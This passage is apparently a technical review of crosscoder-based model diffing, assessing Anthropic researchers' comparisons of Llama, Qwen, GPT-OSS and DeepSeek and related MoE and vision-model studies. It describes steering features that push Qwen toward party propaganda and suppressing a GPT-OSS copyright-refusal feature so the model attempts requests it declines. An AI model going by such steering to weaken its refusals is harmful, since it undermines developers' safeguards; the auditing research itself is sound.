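Claude also sometimes overrated similarity. It gave a similarity of 5 to a feature that steered Llama towards discussing "problems", although Qwen's steered answers were first ordinary offers of help, then repetitions of "the user", and finally broken phrases containing the word "problem". A stricter judge might have called the feature exclusive.

Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge several of these weaknesses, including the score's dependence on the prompts, the judge and the quality of the stitch, and treat the score as a proxy. The crosscoder could help calibrate it. Every shared feature has a decoder vector in Qwen, so a researcher could steer Qwen first with that vector and then with the stitched translation of the feature's Llama vector. If the first produces the expected effect and the second doesn't, the stitch has failed on a concept that both models have. The fraction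 of shared features for which this happens would estimate how many of the 5s are false, at least for features as common as the shared ones.

### Exclusive representations and exclusive concepts

Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to representations, as they do for Qwen's Communist Party feature. A model with no direct linear counterpart to an exclusive feature may still have the concept, perhaps spread over several directions or computed in another way.

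The DFC's output suggests that this is common. Its two exclusive parts contain similar features for hacking, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation, manipulation and jailbreaking, and both models refuse prompts on these subjects in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that the models reach the same behavior through different internal mechanisms. A simpler explanation is that the crosscoder split a shared concept into two features. A researcher could test this by checking whether the two hacking features fire on the same tokens. If they nearly always do, the dictionary should probably have had one shared feature.

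The exclusivity score shows only that one particular map didn't transfer the effect, which isn't enough to support even the narrower claim about representations. In the hiking example, model B has a good direction for the concept, but the map misses it.

In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between translation and concept consistency. Translation means that one model's activation can be converted into the other's through their dictionaries. Concept consistency is stronger and requires individual concepts to match one to one. In theory the two are equivalent if each activation has only one possible code and the dictionaries reconstruct activations perfectly. Dictionaries with more features than dimensions don't guarantee a unique code, and Dhimoila and colleagues found that in practice success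 at either translation or concept consistency doesn't reliably bring success at the other.

They also criticize the crosscoder for combining its encoders' outputs into one code. Training never requires either encoder to produce a meaningful code on its own, and in their tests a single encoder generally couldn't translate between models. A shared feature may therefore fire mainly because of one model's encoder. The persona test can't detect this because it uses only decoder vectors.

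A more direct test of whether Qwen has the hiking concept would be to train a linear probe on Qwen's activations to predict where Llama's hiking feature fires on the same text. If the probe worked on new text, Qwen would have the information in a linearly readable form, regardless of how the stitch mapped the decoder vector. Like any direction fitted this way, the probe might detect related concepts instead, so the new text should include passages about mountains and travel that don't mention hiking.

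## Diffs of released models from different developers

Jiralerspong and Bricken used the DFC to compare two pairs of released models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. According to Anthropic, they chose models that would show whether the DFC could detect notable differences in behavior. They began with Llama and Qwen because earlier research suggested that a DeepSeek model refuses questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, and Qwen also comes from a Chinese company. Because they chose models that probably differed in notable ways, the two diffs can't show how often the method would find something important in an arbitrary pair of models.

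### From thousands of features to a handful

The DFC for Llama and Qwen had 6,553 exclusive features for each model, too many to examine by hand. Jiralerspong and Bricken first dropped features that were dead or hard to describe. A feature counted as hard to describe if Claude 4.1 Opus, using the feature's description, sorted fewer than 16 of 20 texts correctly. Claude then flagged features whose descriptions suggested a safety concern, and the researchers steered the models with some of these. They followed the same procedure for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek.

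| Exclusive features | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the dictionary | 6,553 | 6,553 | 6,533 | 6,533 |
| Not dead | 5,929 | 5,178 | 6,505 | 6,532 |
| Also easy to describe | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Presented as having a clear steering effect | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the second diff, all but 29 of the 13,066 reserved features were in use at the end of training. This is consistent with the earlier concern that the exclusive parts fill up regardless of how many real differences there are between the models.

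The last row counts the features that Jiralerspong and Bricken chose to present because they had the clearest descriptions and effects. They don't say how many others they steered, so it isn't a success rate. They name four more features from the first diff that looked relevant but had no consistent effect: two in Qwen, concerning the Falun Gong religious movement and the origins of COVID-19, and two in Llama, concerning Native American history and conservative attacks on the media, Democrats and technology companies. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that such features capture narrow aspects of a broader feature, or merely correlate with it, and have little causal role of their own.

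Claude flagged features for potential harm, and this step largely determined what the researchers looked at. In the two examples included in Claude's instructions, a feature for cheerful idioms such as "over the moon" counted as harmless, and a feature for advice to cut out gluten or dairy counted as harmful because such advice could be medical misinformation. By this standard, Claude would probably pass over even a large difference in skill or style.

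Claude also judged features by the subject of the text that activates them, which may have little to do with what the features do in the model. For example, a feature that only recognizes descriptions of fights would be flagged as violent. When Jiralerspong and Bricken sorted the flagged features by topic, they had no category for politics or censorship, so the ideological features were presumably among the 46 they classed as "other" for Llama and Qwen.

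### Party alignment in Qwen

The most prominent result is a Qwen feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken call CCP alignment. According to Claude's description, it fires on terms related to human rights in China, political dissent and the persecution of activists and religious groups. The description doesn't mention support for the party. The label includes it because steering Qwen by amplifying the feature makes the model defend the government. The feature may mark a topic as sensitive and trigger the official position on it.

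Unsteered Qwen declines to answer a question about June 4th, 1989. Amplifying the feature to twice its natural maximum produces the statement that the government acted to maintain social stability and national unity. Suppressing the feature produces a description of the protests, the use of the military and civilian casualties. Unsteered Qwen does answer on democracy in Hong Kong, giving the official position, and suppressing the feature produces an answer that also covers pressure on the media and the prosecution of critics. Its unsteered answer on the Uyghurs mentions both government investment and allegations of mass detention.

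To measure the effect, Jiralerspong and Bricken wrote 30 neutral questions on topics such as Tibet, press freedom and internet controls. They asked Claude to rate Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 (open discussion) through 3 (smooth refusal) to 5 (obvious propaganda). The average rating rose when they amplified the feature and fell when they suppressed it, and the answers remained coherent.

They also tested whether the feature represented propaganda in general by using it to steer Qwen's answers to questions about controversies in other countries. Qwen began to talk about the Communist Party, so the feature seems to be specific to China.

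Three narrower Qwen features had a clear effect only when amplified. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested them with the prompt "What's on your mind?", which has nothing to do with China:

- The Hong Kong feature made Qwen declare its loyalty to the country and, at a higher strength, switch to Chinese to praise the government's Hong Kong policy.
- The Taiwan feature made Qwen claim to be the only legitimate government of China.
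- The third feature fires on text about "debt trap diplomacy", the accusation that China gains power over poorer countries by lending them money. Amplifying it made Qwen praise the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad.

The debt trap feature has the same mismatch as the main feature. It fires on criticism of China but produces praise when amplified. Someone reading only the descriptions would have had no reason to expect this, which is a good argument for steering.

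### American exceptionalism in Llama

The Llama feature fires on phrases that compare or describe nations, especially the United States. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, unsteered Llama lists Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. With the feature amplified to half its natural maximum, it names the United States as a leader in seven areas, from military power to quality of life. Claude rated Llama's answers to 30 questions about the United States, and the ratings rose steadily with steering strength while coherence stayed high.

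But suppressing the Llama feature has no notable effect, whereas suppressing the party alignment feature removes something that Qwen normally does. Anthropic describes the Llama feature as controlling the model's tendency to assert American superiority. If it controlled that tendency in ordinary use, suppressing it should make the answers less favorable to the United States. The results show that Llama has a direction that can produce claims of American superiority, but not that Llama tends to make such claims, or tends to make them more than Qwen does.

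The feature may also be partly about the United States as a topic. When Jiralerspong and Bricken asked Llama to describe China, India and Italy, amplifying the feature made it describe the United States instead. They reasonably take this as evidence that the feature isn't a general one for national pride, but a feature that meant "the United States" might have the same effect. This is especially so because they amplified the feature to four to ten times its natural maximum, and the answers for India and Italy became long repetitions about military and economic power. Steering Llama with an ordinary shared feature for the United States would show how much of the praise comes from the topic itself.

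### Steering the other model

For both features, Jiralerspong and Bricken report that steering the other model had almost no effect, and they count this as further evidence of exclusivity. The strength of that evidence depends on which vector they used there. They don't specify it, and their written procedure covers only the model that has the feature.

A DFC sets the decoder vector of a Qwen-exclusive feature to zero in Llama. If Jiralerspong and Bricken steered Llama with that zero vector, they added nothing to its activations, so the lack of an effect would only confirm how they built the dictionary. They may instead have translated the feature's Qwen vector with the stitch they used for the exclusivity score. All the features they highlight in this diff have the maximum score of 5, so steering would then repeat, on a larger scale, a test that these features had already passed, and a poor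 translation could still explain the result.

A fairer test would extract a persona vector for party alignment from Llama's own activations, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did for evil and sycophancy, and then steer Llama with it. If that vector made Llama defend the party as fluently as Qwen does, Llama would also have a usable direction for the behavior, and the models would differ in whether they use such a direction by default. Until somebody runs this test, Anthropic's statement that the party feature is "absent" from the American models goes further than the evidence.

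### Copyright and identity in GPT-OSS

The second diff found a GPT-OSS feature that fires on text in which an AI declines to reproduce copyrighted work, especially song lyrics. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested it with 30 requests for well-known songs, books and films, and 30 harmless questions, such as how to fold a paper airplane.

Suppressing the feature made GPT-OSS refuse less often, but its output became much less coherent. It attempted requests it would normally decline and mostly made up the text. The feature therefore affects whether the model refuses, but not how well it remembers the works. The suppression result is fairly weak evidence by itself, since any disturbance large enough to damage the model's writing might also stop it from refusing. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how often the model still refuses under a disturbance of that size.

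Amplifying the feature gives better evidence. GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the effect is visible in both the reasoning and the answer. With the feature at 0.8 of its natural maximum, the model's reasoning about how to water houseplants includes a reminder not to provide copyrighted text. When reasoning about photosynthesis, the model considers whether an explanation might be copyrighted. It answers both questions, but in another example it refuses to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. General damage to the model wouldn't explain why copyright comes up in all of these examples.

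GPT-OSS's refusal feature has a particular trigger, which is not surprising, since Minder and colleagues found several refusal features in a chat model, each responding mainly to its own triggers. This one is useful in a diff because it matches a difference in the models' ordinary behavior. GPT-OSS often refuses requests for copyrighted text, while the DeepSeek model readily attempts them.

The evidence for the other GPT-OSS feature, which Jiralerspong and Bricken call ChatGPT identity, is much weaker. The feature fires on descriptions of OpenAI as a research organization or company. They amplified it while GPT-OSS answered 30 questions on unrelated subjects, and Claude rated how often each response mentioned GPT or ChatGPT, giving the top rating for six or more mentions. The model mentioned either name reliably only after its writing had started to break down.

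In the published examples, GPT-OSS repeatedly says that the user has told it "You are ChatGPT" when steered at three or four times the natural maximum. This looks more like a fragment of the standard instructions that developers place before a conversation than a model stating its identity. The rating scale can't distinguish between the two, because a repetitive response easily reaches six mentions. The claim also isn't unique to OpenAI's models, since Qwen3-8B calls itself a language model trained by OpenAI in another of Jiralerspong and Bricken's steering examples.

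### Party alignment again in DeepSeek

The diff found another party alignment feature in the DeepSeek model. This feature fires on text about Chinese politics and sensitive topics. Amplifying it makes the model praise the government, suppressing it makes the answers more critical, and the answers stay coherent throughout. Anthropic says this confirms that the method can consistently identify similar behaviors across models.

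A second crosscoder, trained against a different American model, found the same kind of feature. But the two Chinese models are not independent, because DeepSeek started from a Qwen network and its model may have inherited the feature. Related models largely keep the same directions, so researchers could check this by measuring the angle between the two features' decoder vectors, if both come from the same layer.

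Anthropic also describes the DeepSeek model's answer about Tiananmen Square as more truthful when the feature is suppressed. That description is fair for this question, but Claude rated the answers to the China questions only for alignment and coherence, not for accuracy. On another question, whether China is concealing ecological catastrophes, suppressing the feature makes the answer less favorable to the government but no better informed. The unsteered model answers that nothing is concealed. With the feature suppressed, it answers that China has been concealing catastrophes, gives no example and then claims that the concealment wasn't intentional.

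### Which features come back in another run

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs and one standard crosscoder on Llama and Qwen. Three of the DFCs had exclusive parts of 5% and differed only in their random seed. The other two had exclusive parts of 3% and 1%.

| Feature | 5%, seed 1 | 5%, seed 2 | 5%, seed 3 | 3% | 1% | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
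| American exceptionalism | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hong Kong | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| South China Sea | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Falun Gong | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| COVID-19 origins | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Native American history | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
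| Conservative opposition | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| American political discourse | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The party alignment feature appeared in all five DFCs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Five runs are too few to establish how often training finds each feature. A feature that training finds only 55% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of appearing in all five runs.

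The matches also depend on how one reads the feature descriptions. In the 3% DFC, the feature counted as American exceptionalism responds to political rhetoric and persuasive language, particularly strong claims about American politics and achievements. In the standard crosscoder, a feature for partisan language in American politics is listed in a separate row. A stricter reader might count American exceptionalism in three of the five DFCs, and a more generous one might also count it in the standard crosscoder. Comparing where the features fire on the same text would be more reliable than comparing their descriptions.

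When a run lacks a particular feature, another feature may cover the same subject. No separate Taiwan feature appeared in the third 5% run, but the party alignment feature's description includes Taiwan's status along with Tibet and Tiananmen Square. The crosscoder probably divided the same subject matter differently.

A reviewer can remedy this by training several crosscoders. If one run in five finds a certain feature, the reviewer needs 11 runs for a 90% chance of finding it at least once. Each run takes about a day on one processor and can reuse the stored activations. Describing and checking each new dictionary would probably take more resources than training it, unless the reviewer first removed features already found in earlier runs.

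Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude from this comparison that the DFC is better than the standard crosscoder at finding meaningful exclusive features. The standard crosscoder's party alignment feature covered authoritarian regimes broadly, including North Korea. It ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, and the feature for American political discourse ranked 6,063rd. They point out that a reviewer who examined only the top 1,310 features, the number in the exclusive part of the 1% DFC, would have missed both.

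That cut-off disadvantages the standard crosscoder. The 5% DFC has 6,553 exclusive features for each model, and a list that long from the standard crosscoder would include both features. The party alignment features in the second 5% run and the 3% run are also about as broad as the standard crosscoder's, with descriptions that cover communist regimes in general or mention North Korea.

The DFC's real advantage in these runs is that it finds more narrow features, such as those for Hong Kong and Taiwan. This fits the argument by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues that competition for space makes exclusive features broad and mixed. But the reserved space doesn't prevent all mixing, since the Falun Gong feature also responds to objectivism, a philosophy of individual rights with no obvious connection to the movement.

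### The same safety concepts on both lists

Most of the flagged features have nothing to do with ideology or copyright. They concern subjects that any chatbot developer has to deal with, and they appear in the exclusive parts of both models:

| Subject of flagged features | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 46 | 141 | 33 | 44 |
| Violence | 60 | 96 | 29 | 41 |
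| Hacking | 51 | 35 | 25 | 46 |
| Medical misinformation | 16 | 10 | 12 | 24 |
| Manipulation | 7 | 7 | 18 | 9 |
| Everything else | 71 | 62 | 68 | 112 |

These numbers are the strongest evidence in the two diffs against taking "exclusive" literally. The first five subjects account for 469 of the 602 flagged features from Llama and Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken list six pairs of near duplicates for each diff. For example, Qwen has an "exclusive" feature for hacking techniques, and Llama has one for instructions to exploit software vulnerabilities. Yet both models in each diff refuse prompts on such subjects in similar ways.

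Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that many of these features are probably false positives. They also suggest that the two models may produce the same behavior through different mechanisms. That could explain an exclusive feature without a partner, such as Qwen's feature for self-harm or Llama's for environmental damage. It doesn't explain the pairs very well, because in each pair both models have a dedicated feature.

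The coarse descriptions may explain some pairs. Llama has 141 exclusive features for sexual content, so its part of the dictionary must divide the subject very finely, and two features with similar descriptions may fire on different passages. Jiralerspong and Bricken also did not show that these features are safety mechanisms. Web text contains plenty of violence and sex, and a model needs features for them just to predict the next word. If that is what most of these features do, the similar refusals are weak evidence about whether the features are shared.

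The ideological features are more credible as model-exclusive features than the hacking features are. Jiralerspong and Bricken found no Llama-exclusive feature for Chinese government narratives and no Qwen-exclusive feature for American exceptionalism. If the crosscoder had split a shared concept in two, each model should have had an exclusive feature for it.

Qwen's exclusive feature fires on text about persecuted activists, but Llama must also represent Chinese dissent somehow. A shared feature may cover the subject, leaving the exclusive feature to represent whatever Qwen adds, such as a tendency to give the official position. Researchers could look for shared features that fire on the same passages and steer Qwen with them. If those features also produced propaganda, the exclusive feature would be less distinctive than it seems. If they only changed the subject to Chinese politics, the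 evidence for a real difference would be much stronger.

### Screening, surprise and origin

Because so many features are doubtful, a diff can only be a first screen, followed by steering and separate evaluations. Jiralerspong and Bricken intend it to be used this way, as a complement to existing safety tests and red teams, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

The verification mainly tests whether a feature can cause a behavior. It's also worth checking whether the two models differ in that behavior without steering, which only requires asking both the same questions. Copyright refusal passes this check. For American exceptionalism, neither the steady rise in ratings nor the exclusivity score shows that the unsteered models differ.

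How much the diffs discovered is a separate question from how well the features work. Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find ideological features in the first diff because of earlier research on censorship. Finding them was a useful test, because a method that missed a difference already known from the models' behavior would be hard to trust. Anthropic presents party alignment as the kind of "unknown unknown" that ordinary testing can miss, but says in the same post that the known refusals motivated the comparison.

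Copyright refusal is a better example. Jiralerspong and Bricken say they didn't know about this difference beforehand, and it came from the same automated process as the rest. The discovery is modest, because anyone who asked both models for song lyrics would have noticed the difference. But they would first have had to think of asking, and diffing is meant to find differences that people wouldn't think to look for.

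Neither diff can show why a model has a feature. Anthropic notes that a developer may have trained the behavior deliberately, or that it may have emerged unintentionally from the training data. A crosscoder uses only the activations of finished models, and either cause could produce the same direction. For example, Qwen's defense of the government could come from fine-tuning on approved answers or from training on a large amount of official Chinese text.

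Earlier versions of the model could help identify where the party alignment feature came from. If the feature already worked in Qwen's base model, fine-tuning couldn't be its only source. Even then, the developer might have selected the pretraining text to produce the feature, and only records of how the data was chosen could show whether it did.

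## Mixture-of-experts and vision models

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the DFC and also chose both pairs of chat models, so it matters whether crosscoders work for other researchers and on other kinds of model. Two other groups have tried crosscoders, one on small language models it trained for the comparison and the other on vision models.

### A dense network against a mixture of experts

In an ordinary (dense) language model, every token passes through all the weights of every layer. A mixture-of-experts model (MoE) replaces part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them.

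Jiralerspong and Bricken compared GPT-OSS-20B, an MoE, with a dense DeepSeek model. The two models also differ in developer, data and size, so their diff doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Chaudhari and colleagues removed most of these differences by training their own dense model and MoE. Both have five layers and use the same number of weights per token. They trained both for two passes on about a billion tokens, split equally between scientific papers, computer code and simple English stories. The MoE's loss had one extra term to spread tokens evenly across the experts.

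Chaudhari and colleagues first trained a standard crosscoder on the third layer's output. It classed many features as shared even though their two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. They concluded that a standard crosscoder overestimates what such different models share. That conclusion doesn't follow, because even a correctly matched feature can have a cosine similarity near zero when the models were trained separately.

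They then switched to designated shared features. The low sparsity penalty that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had given these features, 0.1 to 0.2 times the ordinary one, led to poor reconstructions with too many active features, and a ratio of about 0.7 worked better. The best crosscoder combined this design with BatchTopK and explained about 87% of the variance:

| Features | Number | Share | Firing rate |
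|---|---|---|---|
| MoE only | 910 | 4% | Higher than shared |
| Dense only | 3,226 | 14% | Lower than shared |
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% | |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the MoE learns fewer but more specialised features, while the dense model spreads information over broader ones. Their feature counts are uncertain, though. A feature counts as dense-only if its decoder vector in the MoE is less than 60% as long as in the dense model. On the scale used here, that is an R of only 0.625, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken required 0.8 in their simulation. The norms also didn't form three clear clusters, so moving the cut-off would change the counts.

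A difference in scale between the two models' activations could also matter, because Chaudhari and colleagues describe no step that removes it. If the dense model's activations were typically 1.7 times as long, even a perfectly shared concept would count as dense-only. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows one way to prevent this. It trains a single crosscoder on a student, the same student after distillation, and the teacher. Before training, it subtracts each model's average activation and divides by a constant so that the total variance is 1. Subtracting the average also removes any large constant offset, which rescaling by length alone does not.

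The designated features may have distorted the shared count as well. Some of the other shared features had decoder vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions in the two models. That would be very unlikely for unrelated directions, but the designated features' identical decoder vectors offer a possible explanation. Suppose that a concept has direction dᴬ in one model and dᴮ in the other. A designated feature must add the same vector to both, and the best compromise is the average. An ordinary feature that fires at the same time can then correct the error by adding a vector to A and its exact opposite to B:

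(dᴬ + dᴮ)/2 + (dᴬ − dᴮ)/2 = dᴬ

(dᴬ + dᴮ)/2 − (dᴬ − dᴮ)/2 = dᴮ

The two features reconstruct the concept perfectly in both models, but the crosscoder counts this shared concept twice. Nobody has checked how often this happens.

The firing rates don't fit the conclusion very well either. A feature that fires more often is usually broader, so the MoE-only features look less specialised than the shared ones, and the dense-only features look more specialised. Competition for space in the dictionary tends to make exclusive features broad, which might explain the MoE-only result but not the dense-only one. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't examine what the features represent, and they list this as future work.

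Better evidence for specialisation comes from studies that don't use crosscoders. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested 12 released models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code. In the MoEs, a single neuron inside an expert was often enough to detect a concept almost perfectly, while dense models usually needed several. The advantage grew as the router used a smaller share of the experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) had found the same trend in toy models.

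The test by Herbst and colleagues somewhat favours the MoEs, because it examined each expert only on the tokens it received and kept the best expert in the model. It also measured neurons inside the experts, whereas the crosscoder reads the residual stream, where the experts' outputs have been added together. Specialised neurons therefore need not produce specialised crosscoder features.

### DINO and CLIP

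Jerpelea and Ananthram compared the vision models DINO, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. Their crosscoder uses blocks of several directions. It divides these blocks in advance, as a DFC divides its features, into 4,096 shared blocks, 2,048 for DINO only and 2,048 for CLIP only.

Trained on layer 10 of both models, it explained 71% of the variance in DINO and 66% in CLIP, and only one block was dead. Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained a separate block dictionary on each model. They then searched the crosscoder for a counterpart to each single-model block, using the correlation between their firing:

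| | DINO's blocks | CLIP's blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered by the crosscoder | 82% | 53% |
| Of those, found in the shared part | 26% | 62% |
| Of those, found in the DINO-only part | 73% | 5% |
| Of those, found in the CLIP-only part | 1% | 33% |

The crosscoder seems to have learned DINO's dictionary well and used the part reserved for DINO heavily. It covered CLIP's dictionary poorly and treated CLIP's features as mostly shared. Jerpelea and Ananthram say this could be because CLIP's visual features are a subset of DINO's or because CLIP's code is harder to recover.

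CLIP's split is close to what chance would produce. Two thirds of the blocks that can reconstruct CLIP are shared, so matches scattered at random among them would be 67% shared and 33% CLIP-only. DINO's split is more surprising, because 73% of its matches are in the DINO-only part and the same calculation would put only 33% there.

The subset explanation also doesn't easily account for the 47% of CLIP's blocks that the crosscoder didn't recover. If DINO had those features too, they would help to reconstruct both models, and the training loss favours such features. The second explanation fits the missing blocks better and also fits CLIP's slightly lower explained variance.

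Many blocks in the DINO-only part probably have at least a weak counterpart in CLIP. When Jerpelea and Ananthram matched the two single-model dictionaries directly, they found a few hundred strong matches and reported that truly private blocks were rare. The DINO-only part therefore doesn't show that CLIP lacks most of what DINO represents.

The percentages also can't describe one-to-one matches if the single-model dictionaries are the ones Jerpelea and Ananthram describe earlier in their paper. Those dictionaries have 16,384 dimensions in blocks of three, or about 5,460 blocks. About 3,270 of DINO's blocks would then have matches among only 2,048 DINO-only blocks, so some of them must share a match. The published result comes from a single layer, and Jerpelea and Ananthram plan a fuller comparison.

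### Can one model produce the code alone?

A crosscoder sums the outputs of all its encoders, so it needs activations from every model to compute its features. Two related designs for vision models compute their features differently.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, let a single model produce the whole code. At each training step:

1. Pick one of the models at random.
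2. Use that model's encoder to turn its activations into a sparse code.
3. Use every model's decoder to reconstruct that model's own activations from this one code.
4. Add up all the reconstruction errors, then update the chosen model's encoder and decoder.

Every encoder therefore has to learn to produce a useful code by itself. Each feature also has a separate activation for each model, so a researcher can find exclusive features by comparing how often a feature fires in each model instead of comparing decoder lengths.

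Thasarathan and colleagues trained a dictionary of 6,144 features on DINOv2, on SigLIP (which, like CLIP, learns from images and text) and on an image classifier. They scored each feature by the entropy of its firing across the models. The score is 1 if the feature fires equally often in all three, log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63 if it fires equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it fires in only one. More than 1,000 features were at the top of the scale, a second group clustered around 0.6, and few were near zero. The features that fired only for DINOv2 included ones for converging perspective lines, tilted scenes and the top faces of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues link these to DINOv2's training to produce consistent outputs for different crops of the same image.

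The method has its own bias towards shared concepts, as Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge. A concept that only DINOv2 has can enter the code only when DINOv2 is the chosen model, and even then it improves only one of the three reconstructions. They also compared the universal dictionary with SAEs trained on each model separately. Only 23% of the universal features had a close match in SigLIP's SAE, 26% in DINOv2's and 38% in the classifier's. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But SAEs vary so much between training runs that this variation could account for many of the unmatched features.

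The second design, *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025), adds up all the models' encoder outputs, as a crosscoder does, but uses the total only to decide which 64 of 8,192 features are active. Each model's values for those 64 features come from its own encoder. A second loss term requires each model's values to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own.

| | Source of the code | Can one model produce it? | Sign of an exclusive feature |
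|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | Sum of all encoders | Not reliably | Decoder vector near zero in the other model |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | One encoder at a time | Yes | Fires for one model only |
| SPARC | Common choice of features, separate values | Only in part | Almost none can appear |

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested SPARC on DINOv2 and on CLIP's image and text encoders. For each feature, they compared the labels of the 50 images that activated it most in each model. SPARC's average overlap was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for a universal sparse autoencoder. When SPARC selected active features separately for each model, its score fell to 0.26.

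This measure favours SPARC, because forcing a feature to be active on the same images makes the top 50 more alike. In another test, which depends less on the design, SPARC was used to locate objects in images from the objects' names, with DINOv2 as the vision model, although DINOv2 was not trained on captions. The predicted regions had an average overlap of 0.143 with the true ones, compared with 0.157 for CLIP, which was built to connect images and text. SPARC therefore seems to align concepts fairly well, but it is a poor tool for diffing because every feature was either active in all three models or dead in all three.

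Dhimoila and colleagues measured what the summed code hides in a crosscoder. They tested designs on DINOv2, SigLIP and an image classifier, scoring how well codes translated between the models and how consistently individual concepts matched:

| | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, summed code | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, each encoder alone | 0.319 | 0.000 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.435 |
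| Coupled SAE | 0.732 | 0.795 |

The Coupled SAE, their own design, gives each model a separate encoder and adds loss terms that reward translation and agreement between the codes. It reached these scores when only 1% of training examples were matched pairs, which would be useful where paired data is scarce.

A crosscoder needs input from both models. This isn't much of a problem in an audit, where the reviewer can run both on the same text, but it matters more when someone wants to interpret one model alone using the shared dictionary. The scores also don't show which design would find the most differences between models, because Dhimoila and colleagues focus on what models have in common.

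The SPARC experiments also provide evidence against one explanation of the DINO and CLIP puzzle, that CLIP's visual features are a subset of DINO's. If they were, a code from DINO should reconstruct CLIP well, and a code from CLIP should reconstruct DINO badly. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues did find this pattern with the universal sparse autoencoder, which explained 42% of CLIP's variance from DINO's code but only 2% of DINO's variance from CLIP's code. But it explained only 11% of DINO's variance even from DINO's own code, so it had mostly failed to learn DINO. SPARC learned both models and explained 56% of the variance in each direction. These results come from an older version of DINO and use one vector per image.

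### Patches in place of tokens

Comparing vision models can avoid the tokenizer problem. These models cut an image into a grid of square patches and compute an activation for each. If both models use the same grid, each patch covers the same pixels in both, so no activations have to be discarded.

Vision models don't always divide an image into the same grid of patches. According to *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a common version of CLIP uses patches 16 pixels wide and a common version of DINOv2 uses patches 14 pixels wide. An image 224 pixels wide therefore has 14 × 14 = 196 patches in CLIP and 16 × 16 = 256 in DINOv2, and most of their edges don't line up. Shrinking DINOv2's copy of the image to 196 pixels wide would give both models a 14 × 14 grid. Using one vector for the whole image would also avoid the mismatch, but would lose all detail about where things are.

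Jerpelea and Ananthram don't say how they paired patches. If the paired patches covered different regions of the image, some shared concepts could have ended up in the exclusive parts, which might help explain the 73% for DINO.

### Separating architecture from training data

An exclusive feature in a diff of Llama and Qwen could be due to the architecture, the training data, the fine-tuning or chance. Training both models on the same data rules out some of these causes. When the dense model is compared with the MoE, the remaining possible causes are the architecture (including the MoE's larger total number of weights), the MoE's extra loss term and chance. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't train a second dense model from another random seed, so they can't say how many of the 4,136 exclusive features are due to chance.

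*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) included this control in a comparison that used separate SAEs instead of a crosscoder. It compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a state-space model. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, whereas a state-space model carries forward a fixed-size summary. Both models use the same tokenizer and training data.

For each Pythia feature, Wang and colleagues found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. They repeated this with a second Pythia model trained from a different seed, and with new SAEs trained on the original Pythia:

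| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs for the same model | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the gap below 1 appears even when the model stays the same. Changing the model's seed lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. Without the two controls, a reader might have attributed the whole gap to the architecture.

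The architecture's real effect may be somewhat larger. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each feature had twice as many candidates for its best match. The closest matches were also mostly simple features, such as those for single words or punctuation marks. An average could hide a few complex concepts that only one architecture has.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger claim about a similar pair, reporting that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature in a smaller Pythia model. The score for each pair of features is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. The highest score was only 0.41, and Nagaraj and colleagues set the threshold for alignment at 0.35 after looking at the range of scores. Two unrelated features that each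 fired on 55% of tokens would score about 0.38 by chance, which is above that threshold. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no random baseline, so the percentage is weak evidence that the two models learned similar features.

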